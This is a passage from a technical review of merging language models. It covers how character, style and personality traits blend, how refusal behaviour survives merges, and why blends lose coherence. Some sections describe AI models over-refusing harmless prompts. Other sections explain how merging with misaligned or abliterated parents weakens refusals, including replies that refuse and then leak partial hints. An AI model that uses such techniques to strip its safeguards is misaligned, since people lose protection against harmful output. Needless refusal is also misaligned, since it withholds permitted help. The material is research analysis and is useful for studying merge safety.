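Whether the merged model still plays the same character depends on what the user wants to keep. If a character is mainly a name, a life story and a way of speaking, its temperament could change without affecting the rest. The merged model still introduces itself as Beethoven, and an outgoing Beethoven may be what the user asked for. But temperament and life story are hard to separate. The original Beethoven explained his shyness by his childhood, so a version who was never shy either has a different childhood or no longer connects it to his temperament.

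The published sample replies also suggest that the characters lost some detail. Asked whether he is sociable, the original Beethoven says he would rather compose than go to social gatherings. The merged one calls himself a "social butterfly" and doesn't mention music. Hermione, from the Harry Potter books, originally worries about Ron, Harry and the mission to defeat Voldemort. After the researchers add low neuroticism, she says she likes to be prepared and mentions none of them. Voldemort seems to keep more of his character when given low conscientiousness. He says that "plans are for the weak", which changes his habits but keeps his contempt for others.

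A handful of replies can't show how common such losses are, and the interview measures only traits. A further test could ask the original and merged Beethoven models the same factual questions about his life, remove the names from their replies, and check whether readers can still identify the character. The test would also need a third model with the character delta at 0.6 and no trait delta. If that model's replies also left out the music, the lower character weight would be the cause, and the maker could fix the problem by raising it.

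The deltas also worked in models that other people had trained. Adding the high-extraversion delta to a public Korean fine-tune of the same instruct model raised its extraversion score from 3.15 to 4.44, while adding the low-extraversion delta lowered it only to 3.00. In a Chinese fine-tune that started at 2.25, the high delta raised the score to 3.75 and the low delta lowered it to 2.13. The deltas came from training on English dialogues alone, so they must carry more than a preference for certain English words.

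### Halfway between two styles

Someone who averages a formal parent model with a casual one hopes for something in between. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, tested this with the pretrained Llama 2 7B. For each of five attributes (sentiment, politeness, formality, simplicity and humour), they trained one adapter on text from each end of the scale. For simplicity, they used short children's stories at one end and chapters of novels at the other. They took a weighted average of the two resulting models, giving the model from the high end of the scale a merge weight of α. Each blend continued 1,000 story prompts three times. A separately trained classifier for each attribute scored the text from 0 to 1.

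The researchers trained more models on mixed data to set targets for how the blended models should write. The target for the blend with α = 0.3 was a model trained on 30 percent polite and 70 percent impolite text. The table gives the average distance between each method's scores and those of the targets. The two alternative methods don't change the weights, but adjust the base model's prediction at every step. DExperts does this using the difference between the two fine-tunes' predictions, while model arithmetic uses the difference between the predictions of two copies of the base model given different prompts.

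| Method | Sentiment | Politeness | Formality | Simplicity | Humour | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.036 | 0.041 | 0.006 | 0.066 | 0.105 | 0.051 |
| DExperts | 0.066 | 0.132 | 0.105 | 0.161 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Model arithmetic | 0.075 | 0.177 | 0.088 | 0.143 | 0.276 | 0.152 |

The weighted average missed its target by about 0.05 and came closest on everything except humour. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis repeated the test on four other base models, including two from the newer Qwen3 family, and found average errors of 0.053 to 0.062. DExperts came closer on these models than on Llama 2 7B, with errors of 0.058 to 0.089, so it was sometimes only slightly worse than the weighted average.

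Politeness, formality and simplicity rose almost linearly with the merge weight α. Sentiment and humour changed most in the middle of the range and levelled off near both ends.

One of the prompts sends the reader through a rip in time. At the complex end, the story continues with "a yellow sun butchered and bleeding in an ugly sky". At α = 0.7, children run off to play in a forest, and at the simple end the narrator says it is 1828 in London. The language becomes simpler, but the subject also changes, because the training texts were novels and children's stories, which are about different things. A classifier trained on the same sources may also respond partly to subject matter.

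Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, avoided some of this problem by changing the style of answers to the same instructions. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answer 7,000 everyday instructions in opposite styles, such as concise and verbose, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on each set. They then subtracted one fine-tune from its opposite:

σ = θ_verbose − θ_concise

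The subtraction cancels whatever both models learned in the same way, such as how to answer a question. Adding λσ to the concise model gives a weighted average of the two models when λ is between 0 and 1. The researchers tried values from −0.5 to 1.5.

They measured length in tokens (pieces of text), word difficulty in syllables per word, and sentence complexity by the distance between grammatically connected words. Classifiers scored sentiment and politeness. To compare such different units, Wang and colleagues rescaled each measure M so that the two fine-tunes scored 0 and 1, and averaged the squared distance from a straight line:

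m(λ) = [M(λ) − M(0)] / [M(1) − M(0)], error = average of (m(λ) − λ)²

The table gives these errors multiplied by 100.

| Style | Merging | Training on mixed data | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.34 | 0.31 | 28.10 |
| Word difficulty | 0.15 | 0.56 | 21.81 |
| Sentence complexity | 0.13 | 0.63 | 54.00 |
| Sentiment | 1.49 | 0.25 | 1.53 |
| Politeness | 1.58 | 0.91 | 82.72 |

Judging by the square root of the error, merging typically missed the line by about 4 percent of the gap between the two parents for sentence complexity and about 13 percent for politeness. Training on mixed data looks better for three of the styles, but its results only cover values of λ from 0 to 1, the easier part of the range.

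Prompting did far worse than merging on four styles and practically the same on sentiment, though Wang and colleagues say its errors were substantially higher for all five. They also prompted the instruct version of Qwen, not the fine-tunes they merged. Their prompts described the style and stated the desired intensity. Sun and colleagues, who found prompting better, used phrases such as "a bit" and "very", which a model may follow more easily than a precise intensity.

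Rescaling also hides how small some of the changes were. On a politeness scale from 0 to 3, where higher means ruder, the polite parent scored 1.85 and the rude parent 2.07. Merging therefore moved smoothly between two models whose classifier scores barely differed. Sentiment had a wider range, from 1.43 to 2.69 on a scale from 0 to 4, so that result is stronger evidence about tone.

Both studies report average scores, which don't show whether a halfway model blends its parents' tones or switches between them. A model that is moderately polite in every reply can have the same average as one that is charming in half its replies and insulting in the other half. The mixed-data targets don't settle this either, since a model trained on polite and impolite texts could learn to alternate between them. One example from Wang and colleagues suggests blending. When asked to describe a teacher, the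 two parents used 1.60 and 1.94 syllables per word, and a merge between them used 1.76 in a single answer. But this is only one example, and syllable counts are easier to blend than tone. The difference matters a great deal for role-play, because a character that switches between tones would seem unstable. Publishing the spread of scores for each merge weight would show whether the model blends or switches.

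### When the style meets another model

Wang and colleagues also added their style differences to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had gone through much more elaborate assistant training. The same merge weight usually had less effect on this model. Sentiment changed 35 percent as much as in the original experiment, sentence complexity 51 percent, politeness 69 percent and word difficulty 76 percent, but length changed 123 percent as much. When the instruct model solved school mathematics problems, length, word difficulty and complexity all changed less than half as much as in the original experiment.

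The researchers offer two reasons. The first experiment started from one extreme of each style, while the instruct model starts closer to the middle and has less room to change. The task also limits the style, since an explanation of a sum can only be so ornate. The personality scores of Sun and colleagues' instruct model also suggest that the starting point matters, since a model that is already agreeable has little room to become more so.

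A hobbyist who uses a recipe's merge weights with a different instruct model could therefore get noticeably more or less of the intended style.

### Styles that change together

A role-play fine-tune differs from an assistant in many ways, so its maker also needs to know whether changing one feature changes others. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis took weighted averages of models for several attributes and found that most attributes hardly affected one another. For sentiment, politeness and simplicity, each score rose evenly as the merge weight of its model increased, whichever of the other two models made up the rest.

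Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis found that humour and formality were entangled when they merged models for humour, formality and simplicity. The humour and formality scores were each high near the matching model but also near others in the trio, and the most neutral text came from a mixture of the three. If the classifier already rates a humorous parent's text as formal, adding more of that parent can raise the formality score even as the formal parent's share falls. Such side effects stayed small until the correlated model's share reached about 0.4 to 0.6. An even blend of two parents gives each a share of 0.5, so hobbyists could easily run into these effects.

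Models learn some links between traits during fine-tuning, before any merging. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the rude model also used shorter words than the polite one (1.30 syllables on average against 1.55) and scored higher for negative sentiment (2.54 against 1.89). Training for rudeness shifted sentiment about half as far as training the model directly to be negative, and simplified the vocabulary by about half the gap between the "easy" and "hard" models. The rude answers in the training data had almost the same averages as the rude model's output, so the model learned these links from its examples.

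When the researchers combined two styles at different strengths, each measure changed roughly in proportion to both merge weights, so side effects like these are predictable. Someone who wants a rude character with an elaborate vocabulary could add some of the "hard" style to compensate. Hobbyists can't easily do this, because their parent models don't come as matched pairs that differ mainly in one style.

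### What makers and users report

The style experiments suggest that when two parents differ in the same feature, such as how ornate their prose is, a plain average lands somewhere between them. They also suggest that averaging dilutes a trait that only one parent has. This is less attractive than the combination of strengths that makers of role-play merges usually describe, as Gryphe did with MythoMax.

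Scores from Sun and colleagues give a rough idea of how much averaging weakens a trait. Suppose someone averages four fine-tunes of their instruct model, one with low agreeableness and three with the instruct model's usual agreeableness. If the score changes linearly with merge weight, the blend would score about 3.5, compared with 4.24 for the instruct model and 1.33 for the low-agreeableness parent. A user who liked that parent for its villains might find the blend only slightly cold. Adding that parent's delta at a merge weight of 1 would preserve more of its low agreeableness, provided the other deltas didn't interfere.

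Some of the most vivid community reports about tone concern layer stacks, such as miquliz and the "unhinged" Llama 3 stack by mlabonne. A stack has no merge weight to vary, so these reports can't show whether tone follows the proportions of a blend.

ChuckMcSneed's tests of Goliath's parents come closer to a controlled comparison because they include two blends at normal depth, each made by adding one parent's changes to the other as an adapter. Both blends scored 11 of 14 for writing. The matching scores make sense, because the blends would have had the same weights if each adapter had captured all of a parent's changes and ChuckMcSneed had added it at full strength. Their command scores differed by two points, though, which shows how much extracting the adapters or chance could alter a result.

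Both blends scored slightly higher for writing than the better parent, while a score halfway between the parents would have been about 9.4. This doesn't contradict the style experiments, because adding full changes is different from averaging them, and ChuckMcSneed graded quality, such as whether a poem rhymed, rather than a tone that could lie between two others. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single round of grading that wasn't blind.

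The cards for MythoMax and Nova-Mythra-12B give no tone scores for the merge and its parents, so they can't show which parent's manner the blend took on. Existing methods could test this. One could average two role-play parents at five merge weights and give all the models the same interview and scenes. Readers who don't know the recipes would rate the replies for features such as warmth, wordiness and menace. If the ratings moved steadily from one parent's to the other's as the weights changed, the laboratory results would apply to role-play blends. If they jumped, or if the middle blends had a manner that neither parent had, makers would be right to choose by trial and error instead of by recipe.

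## Refusal and compliance in the blend

A merged model's tone can fall halfway between two others, but when asked for a violent scene, the model usually either writes it or declines. Makers who combine an instruct model with an uncensored one want the result to follow instructions like the first model but without the refusals. A merge can change whether a model attempts a request without changing how well it follows the user's conditions, such as a length limit or a first-person narrator, or the reverse.

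### A parent that refuses and a parent that grades

Choudhary and colleagues merged their two Gemma-3-1B-IT fine-tunes at equal weights using four methods. The refusal model had learned from 262,000 examples to refuse adversarial prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's training. The other model graded medical prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Model | Correct harm grades | Adversarial prompts refused | Harmless prompts not refused |
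|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B-IT (base) | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading fine-tune | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal fine-tune | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP merge | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

All four merges preserved refusal but lost the grading ability. The linear merge contains only half of the refusal delta, yet it kept 88 percent of the increase in refusals that the full delta had produced over the base model. It kept only 16 percent of the increase in grading accuracy.

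The refusal parent also refused 26 percent of harmless prompts. The linear merge reduced this to 19 percent, and SLERP, which amounted to averaging here, had about the same result. TIES and DARE-TIES left the rate almost unchanged. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) also reports that existing merging methods failed to resolve the conflict between refusing harmful requests and not refusing harmless ones.

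Picking one of four grades at random would give a grading score of about 25 percent. The base model scored 0.3 percent, so most of its replies probably contained no usable grade. The fine-tune had to learn an answer format as well as how to judge harm. A merge that could still tell mild harm from severe harm might score close to zero if it replied in ordinary sentences.

The grading parent's other scores have a similar problem. It refused 0.8 percent of adversarial prompts and no harmless ones, presumably because it answered everything with a grade. That counts as perfect compliance on harmless prompts, even if a user who asked for a recipe received only the number 0. The experiment therefore pairs a model that refuses with one that gives grades instead of doing what the user asks. An uncensored parent, which writes what the user requests, could behave differently in a merge.

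### Does the longer delta win?

Choudhary and colleagues attribute the collapse to the difference in length between the two deltas. The deltas were nearly orthogonal rather than opposed, but the refusal delta had a length of 0.84 to 1.41 in each layer, while the grading delta had a length of only 0.20 to 0.35. TIES favours larger changes when signs conflict, and it favoured the refusal delta in 73.5 percent of those conflicts.

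The refusal model was trained on about 29 times as much data as the grading model, which probably explains much of the difference in length. The researchers therefore retrained it on 9,000 examples, the same number used for the grading model, and repeated every merge.

| Model, equal data | Correct harm grades | Adversarial prompts refused | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading fine-tune | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
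| Refusal fine-tune | 0.4% | 77.0% | 69.1% |
| Linear merge | 10.5% | 58.8% | 81.9% |
| SLERP merge | 10.5% | 58.8% | 81.9% |
| TIES merge | 0.4% | 69.2% | 79.1% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 20.0% | 29.2% | 92.4% |

With a smaller refusal delta, grading got slightly worse under three of the four methods. It should have partly recovered if the length of the delta had been suppressing it.

The formula for the linear merge suggests another explanation. Both runs compute

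θ = θ_base + ½τ_grading + ½τ_refusal

and the grading term is identical in both. Accuracy was 12.7 percent beside the large refusal delta and 10.5 percent beside the smaller one. Perhaps half of the grading delta is simply too little to make the model produce grades, whatever accompanies it. An even average of the grading fine-tune and the unmodified base would test this. If that model also scored around 12 percent, dilution would account for the loss and the refusal parent would be nearly irrelevant to it.

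The size of the refusal delta does seem to affect refusal itself. Merging in half of the large delta kept 88 percent of its parent's gain over the base model, while half of the smaller one kept 62 percent. Delta size affected DARE-TIES even more. With the smaller delta, it refused 29.2 percent of adversarial prompts, about the same as the base model, and graded better than any other merge. The researchers think the random dropping removed enough of the refusal changes to preserve some of the grading ability.

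Choudhary and colleagues read the rerun as support for delta size as the immediate cause, with the caveat that the retrained parent also refused less often, at 77 percent instead of 88. Because delta size and refusal strength fell together, the rerun cannot separate their effects. The researchers propose keeping the original models and rescaling the deltas to equal length before merging. Rescaling also weakens the behaviour, so the shortened refusal delta would still need to be tested on its own.

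It is also unclear how far the rerun closed the gap in length. The published figure is the share of entries in the refusal delta larger than 0.002, which fell about 40-fold, from 0.10 to 0.002 percent. The number of extreme entries can fall much faster than the length. If the entries followed a bell curve, the typical entry would have to shrink by only about 23 percent to produce that drop. Real deltas tend to have more extreme entries than a bell curve, so the true figure may be quite different. With equal data and training settings, the two deltas may well have ended up similar in length, but the published figure isn't enough to establish that.

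### What happened to the attention heads

The researchers also looked for where grading was lost. The model has 104 attention heads, four in each of 26 layers. For each model, they used a program to search for the smallest set of heads that kept performance within 3 percent of its original level when every other head's output was replaced with its average over 128 prompts.

The grading model needed 76 heads and the refusal model 63, with 46 in common. The linear merge still needed 14 of the 17 heads that only the refusal model had used, but fewer than half of the 30 that only the grading model had used. TIES showed nearly the same imbalance. The DARE-TIES result makes this imbalance weaker evidence that the refusal parent had displaced the grading parent. That merge needed 18 of the 30 grading-only heads and only 5 of the 17 refusal-only heads, yet it refused more adversarial prompts than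 any other merge and could not grade at all.

Every merge kept between 49 and 65 percent of the heads that the grading model had needed, but none exceeded 12.9 percent accuracy. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the heads were still in use but that their merged weights no longer did the original job. A head that once helped with grading might now contribute to refusal. The merges also relied on four to eight heads that neither parent had needed, so a merge is not simply a set of intact parts taken from each parent.

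In the rerun with equal data, each parent needed 62 heads, and the imbalance in head survival mostly disappeared, except under TIES. Grading remained poor even though the heads survived more evenly.

### Can delta size explain other merges?

Other studies disagree about which parent prevails. According to Choudhary and colleagues, Hammoud and colleagues (2024) showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety. *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes the same result. In its account, a single misaligned model dominated the merge, replies became more toxic and more attacks succeeded, while scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed. In the Gemma experiment, by contrast, the refusing parent dominated.

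Differences in delta size could reconcile these results. When parents disagree about refusing, the blend may follow the parent with the larger delta, whether that parent refuses or complies. Hammoud and colleagues' merges fit this hypothesis only if the misaligned parent moved further from the base than the aligned ones did. That is plausible for a heavily trained model, but confirming it would require measuring the deltas.

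Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, provide a harder case. They trained one copy of Llama 2 to prefer helpful answers and another to prefer harmless ones, using pairs of answers that people had ranked separately on each quality. They altered the data to include refusals, which they counted as completely harmless and unhelpful. They then merged the two copies and had GPT-4 compare the answers with those of a third model, trained for both goals in turn. The table shows how often the third model won, so a lower number is better for its rival. The parents' figures are for the version with 7 billion weights.

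| Rival | Third model's wins, helpfulness | Third model's wins, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful parent | 47.7% | 65.8% |
| Harmless parent | 68.6% | 46.3% |
| Merge of the two | 79.0% | 41.2% |

Lou and colleagues say that the harmless parent became dominant, and the merge did even worse on helpfulness than that parent. The helpfulness test had 805 questions, so a ten-point gap is too large for chance. The merge also did better on harmlessness than either parent, but that test had only 300 questions, so the lead could be chance. The same pattern holds against the parents with 13 billion weights.

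A longer delta would explain why a merge lies close to one parent, but not why it lies beyond that parent. There is also little reason to expect the deltas to differ in length. Lou and colleagues trained both parents as adapters of the same size, at the same learning rate, on rankings from the same dataset, though they don't report the lengths. They suggest that harmless answers follow simpler patterns than helpful ones, refusals being the obvious example. The same apology can answer thousands of requests, whereas a helpful answer has to be specific to its request. If merging damages both deltas, the apology should be easier to preserve.

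They also merged two reward models, which score answers instead of writing them. The helpful one picked the more helpful answer 67.1 percent of the time, and the harmless one picked the more harmless answer 71.0 percent of the time. The merged model scored 51.2 percent on helpfulness and 48.2 percent on harmlessness, which is about chance. The opposing preferences seem to have cancelled out, and neither parent dominated. The same conflict between goals can therefore have a different outcome in a model that produces text.

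*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) offers a case in which both parents survived. The researchers started from the pretrained Llama 3 8B and added two full deltas, one from the instruct version and one from a model specialized in medicine or finance:

θ = θ_base + τ_domain + τ_instruct

This method is called MergeAlign. One classifier model labeled the replies to 3,021 risky prompts as safe or unsafe, and another labeled the replies to 659 prompts written to provoke harmful answers. The merged models were as safe as the instruct model and lost little of their specialist knowledge.

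The researchers report that each merge was about equally far from both parents in weight space. If they added both deltas at full strength, as the formula says, subtracting the domain model from the merge leaves τ_instruct and subtracting the instruct model leaves τ_domain, so equal distances mean deltas of about equal length. The hypothesis predicts two deltas of similar length, with neither parent dominant. But at full strength neither delta is diluted, so the result fits almost any theory in which the two don't interfere.

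SLERP merges of the same parents did about as well on medicine and finance but scored about 10 percent lower on safety. The researchers suspect that changing all the weights caused interference. A simpler possible explanation is that SLERP between sibling models is close to averaging, which would keep only about half of the instruct delta. If so, half of the delta still produced most of the safe behaviour, much as in the Gemma merge.

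The method failed for mathematics. Adding the deltas of Qwen 2.5's instruct and mathematics models reduced both safety and mathematical skill. The hypothesis that the longer delta decides the outcome cannot explain this, because mathematical skill should have survived if the mathematics delta was longer, and safety if the instruct delta was longer.

Delta size probably influences how much refusal survives, as the two Gemma runs suggest, but it cannot explain all of these results. They also seem to depend on how much of a delta each behaviour needs. Refusing may need little, while grading harm in a fixed format may need nearly all of it. The source of the refusals matters too. When the base is a pretrained model, nearly all refusal training sits in the instruct parent's delta, and averaging dilutes it. When the base is an instruct model, it already contains that training, and averaging dilutes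 whatever an uncensored parent has changed. Two recipes with the same parents but different bases could therefore produce opposite results, one favouring compliance and the other refusal.

### Between a pretrained model and its assistant

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, varied the strength of assistant training directly by merging Gemma-3-12B's pretrained and instruct versions, mainly with SLERP. They tested the blends on ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech, and WMDP, which measures knowledge useful for causing serious harm. They also ran IFEval, which checks whether a reply meets explicit conditions such as a minimum number of words.

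| Weight of the instruct model | Toxicity safety (higher is safer) | Hazardous knowledge (lower is safer) | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2 |
| 1 (instruct) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1 |

At a merge weight of 0.9, the blend kept almost all of the instruct model's ability to follow instructions but lost about two thirds of its gain in toxicity safety. At 0.5, the blend lost all of the safety gain and about half of the gain in following instructions. Someone who tested only instruction following would therefore find the 0.9 blend almost the same as the instruct model.

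Qwen-2.5-7B behaved similarly. Its instruct version scored 82.8 for toxicity safety, its pretrained version scored 60.3, and the nine blends between them scored from 57.8 to 59.3. Hu and colleagues argue that a merge is inherently at least as safe as the pretrained model, which anyone can already download. But their Qwen blends scored slightly below the pretrained model on toxicity safety, and most scored slightly above it on hazardous knowledge. The mathematics of merging does not guarantee that a blend will be at least as safe as the pretrained model.

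Neither safety score is a refusal rate. Six of Gemma's models, from the pretrained one to the even blend, scored 43.2 or 43.3 on ToxiGen. Scores this similar would be odd if the models were writing freely, but expected if each one gave the same answer to every question. Hu and colleagues describe the test as measuring generated toxicity, but ToxiGen was made to detect hate speech, so the score may show whether a model recognizes a hateful statement rather than whether it would write one. In that case, the result resembles the collapse of harm grading in the smaller Gemma, since recognition fades quickly in both as its delta shrinks, and it is not evidence about refusal.

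The hazardous-knowledge score stayed within about three points for Gemma and four for Qwen, which shows that the blends neither gained nor lost much knowledge. A model that correctly answers a question about a dangerous substance may still refuse to explain how to make it, so a flat score is weak evidence of how willing the blends are to comply.

### Refusals that give way

A count of refusals also misses replies that both refuse and comply. Roy and colleagues merged a safety-trained version of Llama 3 8B with fine-tunes for other tasks. They compared plain averaging with their own method, AlignMerge, which penalizes movement along the weight directions that matter most for safety. In their examples, some replies from the plain merges open with a refusal and then give partial hints. Others decline but spend much of their length describing what people in that situation typically do. The plain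 merges also sometimes refused harmless questions about basic medical triage or making code run faster.

Roy and colleagues detected refusals partly by looking for phrases such as "cannot help with that". Phrase matching alone would count a reply as a refusal even if it went on to leak a hint, which is why they also had a language model judge whether replies were harmful. They drew the prompts at random and kept each model's first answer, so they didn't hand-pick striking failures. But they don't say how often each failure occurred, and a few examples cannot show whether partial refusals are common in merges.

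In role-play, such a reply would look like a character stepping out of the story to object and then carrying on. This could be how a half-strength refusal appears in text. The opening words of a reply and its later sentences depend on different predictions, so a merged model might still open with an apology but no longer stop there. Roy and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their task models also sometimes gave hints after a refusal, so a merge could have inherited the whole pattern from them.

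The toxicity scores suggest that merged models lean toward the permissive side. A classifier flagged 6.1 percent of the safety model's replies as toxic, compared with 25.8 and 24.1 percent for the two task models. Among the merges, the figure was 22.7 percent for the plain average, 17.6 percent for TIES and 8.3 percent for AlignMerge.

Those figures may be unreliable. Roy and colleagues also report that the safety model had moved 0.18 from the instruct model along the safety-related directions, the task models 0.24 and 0.27, and their plain average 0.31. An average with positive merge weights can't be further from the instruct model than its furthest parent, so either the merge was not a plain average or one of the numbers is wrong. Roy and colleagues also credit MergeAlign to Hammoud and colleagues and describe it as tuning merge weights on safety data, which is different from the method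 that added two full deltas. The ranking of methods depends on these numbers, unlike the examples of partial refusals.

### Averaging with an abliterated parent

An abliterated model is a useful case because it often has an exact unedited counterpart. Let e be the change that the edit made to the weights. An even average of the two models is

½θ_instruct + ½(θ_instruct + e) = θ_instruct + ½e

so it contains exactly half of the edit. Its refusal rate doesn't have to fall halfway between those of its parents.

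Suppose a model refuses whenever some internal signal is greater than 1, and a blatantly harmful request produces a signal of 3 and a borderline one a signal of 1.5. The abliterated model has no signal, so it refuses neither. If a blend with half of the edit keeps half of the signal, it has 1.5 for the blatant request, which it still refuses, and 0.75 for the borderline one, which it now answers. The blend would look like the unedited model on a test of blatant requests and like the abliterated model on a test of borderline ones, and a test that mixed the two could produce any refusal rate in between.

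A real model has no single switch of this kind. The edit may affect many layers, and each layer's altered output passes through further non-linear steps, so halving the edit may not halve the signal. In the measurements above, behaviour also didn't change in proportion to the weights. Half of a refusal delta kept 88 percent of the added refusals in Gemma-3-1B, while nine tenths of an instruct delta kept about a third of the added toxicity safety in Gemma-3-12B. Neither experiment used an abliterated parent, so the results can't be used to calculate how much of an abliteration edit's effect would remain after a merge.

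Averaging can also restore a model's caution by accident. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that fine-tuning can make a model less safe, and that merging the fine-tuned model with its earlier version reduces this loss of safety while improving performance on the new task. Someone who adds an instruct model to a role-play blend to help it keep track of a scene is doing much the same thing, and may also bring in some of the instruct model's refusals.

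### Refusal rates of community merges

None of these studies tested a popular role-play blend. The model cards for MythoMax and Nova-Mythra-12B give no refusal rates for the merge or its parents. The large study of public fine-tunes didn't count refusals either, and ChuckMcSneed's report on refusals in miquliz describes one user's experience with a layer stack.

The closest thing to a measurement of how merging affects refusal is the UGI Leaderboard's willingness score for the *DeLERP* merge, which fell while the merge's writing score rose. Merging can apparently improve a model's writing while making it less willing to answer. But this was a single merge that barely changed the weights, so the drop could be noise. The parents were also not the role-play and uncensored models that hobbyists usually combine.

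Laboratory prompts may also be a poor guide to how a blend handles fiction. Roy and colleagues made some of their stress tests by rewriting harmful requests as stories about a character, and the prompts for Choudhary and colleagues' grading model also included role-play versions. A parent trained to refuse such disguised requests could learn to treat fiction itself as a sign of harm. A role-play blend that includes this parent might then refuse to write an ordinary villain. Researchers could test this by giving a blend and each of its parents the same harmless scenes with dark subject matter, along with plainly harmful requests, and counting full refusals, partial refusals and completed answers separately. They would also need to check the completed answers against the user's instructions, because a blend that never refuses may still write the user's turns.

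## Where blends lose coherence

A blend can become incoherent for four reasons: the merge weights move it too far from the base, the parents' deltas interfere, the parents use different chat formats, or averaging shrinks the activations passed between layers. These problems have different symptoms and need different repairs. A blend that writes the user's lines may have damaged weights, or it may just lack a reliable way to end its own reply.

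### Moving too far from the base

Researchers usually detect a damaged model by its perplexity on ordinary text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p_i)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p_i is the probability the model gave token i based on the text before it. A model that gives every token in the text a probability of 1/5 has a perplexity of 5, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

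When Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis blended opposite styles, the blends had an average perplexity of 4.95, slightly better than the 5.04 of models trained on mixed data. They also extrapolated beyond the two parent models by setting α below 0 or above 1. The style scores kept changing smoothly until α reached about −1 or 2. Beyond that, perplexity rose sharply, the wording became less varied and the scores moved unpredictably.

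Those limits describe a line between two fine-tunes, not a path outward from the base. At α = 2, the blend is

θ_base + 2τ_high − τ_low

If both deltas have length L, this point is 2.2L from the base when they are orthogonal and 3L when they are opposite.

Sun and colleagues tested merges at increasing distances from the base model. Adding a single personality delta did not harm instruction following even at a distance of 2L, where L is the length of one delta. Adding five deltas together did harm it once their merge weights totaled more than 2, or about 0.4 each. If the five were orthogonal, that blend would be only 0.9L from the base, so distance alone can't explain the drop.

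Interference is one possible explanation, and another is that the deltas share a component. All the fine-tunes learned from the same collection of dialogues, so each probably picked up the general manner of those dialogues along with its trait. A change that all five deltas share grows with the sum of the merge weights, so at a total of 2 it is as strong as in a single delta merged at a weight of 2. The cosines between the deltas would show whether this happened. If it did, anyone merging models with similar training data would need to watch the total merge weight as well as the individual weights.

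These limits don't carry over to other models, because a merge weight multiplies deltas of very different lengths. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) merged the mathematics and coding versions of Qwen2.5-7B in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*. The scores are percentages, and the tests in the last two columns require the model to write out its answers.

| Approximate merge weight of each parent | Average of six tests | School mathematics | Programming |
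|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 68.1 | 83.8 | 56.7 |
| 0.15 | 63.4 | 69.2 | 33.5 |
| 0.25 | 49.5 | 23.0 | 13.4 |
| 0.35 | 35.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 28.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two parent models scored 61.5 and 64.8 on the six tests, but their equal-weight average was useless, with a perplexity of about 460,000 against 8.6 for the base. Sharing a base model was not enough to keep the blend coherent. However, the researchers merged only the feed-forward weights and left attention at its base values, so a mismatch between the two may account for part of the damage.

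Blends this badly damaged are easy to recognize. In a separate coding test, merging these parents with seven standard methods produced runs of zeros, fragments in several languages, empty code blocks and repeated pieces of the prompt.

A merge can collapse even when its parents are similar. Lee and colleagues also merged the coding model with its instruct version, whose delta is nearly the same. With a merge weight of 0.25 for each, the result lies about halfway between the base and the coding model in the weights they merged. It scored 39.3, while the models at the two ends scored 68.1 and 64.8. This looks like a loss barrier between a model and its descendant, similar to the one *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* found after fine-tuning with a large learning rate.

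The researchers then deliberately caused a collapse. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. After each copy had trained on a billion tokens, the merge scored 55.4, close to the base model's 56.1. After roughly another billion tokens at five times the learning rate, the merge fell to 35.8. Testing only the parents would not have revealed this, because both had become better at predicting their own kind of text.

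Two of the study's merges included a role-play model, and neither collapsed. One combined the mathematics model with EVA, a role-play fine-tune, and scored 68.1, the same as the base. But the researchers first shortened each delta to the length of the shortest one. Judging by their measurements, this cut the mathematics delta to less than one percent of its length, so the blend was almost the base model. An ordinary 50:50 average skips this step, so we can infer little from this result about how safe such an average would be.

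The same problem limits the repair Lee and colleagues propose. Their method, PRISM, averages the deltas, sets entries smaller than a threshold to zero and shrinks the rest by that threshold. In the mathematics and coding merge, it kept 0.1 percent of the entries and 2.2 percent of the average's length, and the score returned to 67.8. Multiplying the whole average by 0.022 worked about as well on the six tests. Both repairs do more to restore the base model's performance than to preserve the blend. PRISM scored slightly above the base on four coding tests, so a little of what the parents had learned may survive, but someone making a role-play model could lose most of the character the merge was meant to add.

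### Interference among many parents

Adding parents doesn't necessarily make a blend less coherent. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, task arithmetic did best with all twelve public fine-tunes. According to the study's appendix, Mergekit's normalization setting divided the combined delta by the total merge weight, so each parent contributed one twelfth of its delta and the result was a plain average rather than a sum.

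Multiplying this average by factors from 0.1 to 1.9 hardly changed accuracy. A factor of 10, which gave each parent's delta a merge weight of 0.83, reduced accuracy significantly. Without normalization, accuracy fell quickly even between 0.1 and 1.9, because a sum of near-orthogonal deltas is much longer than their average.

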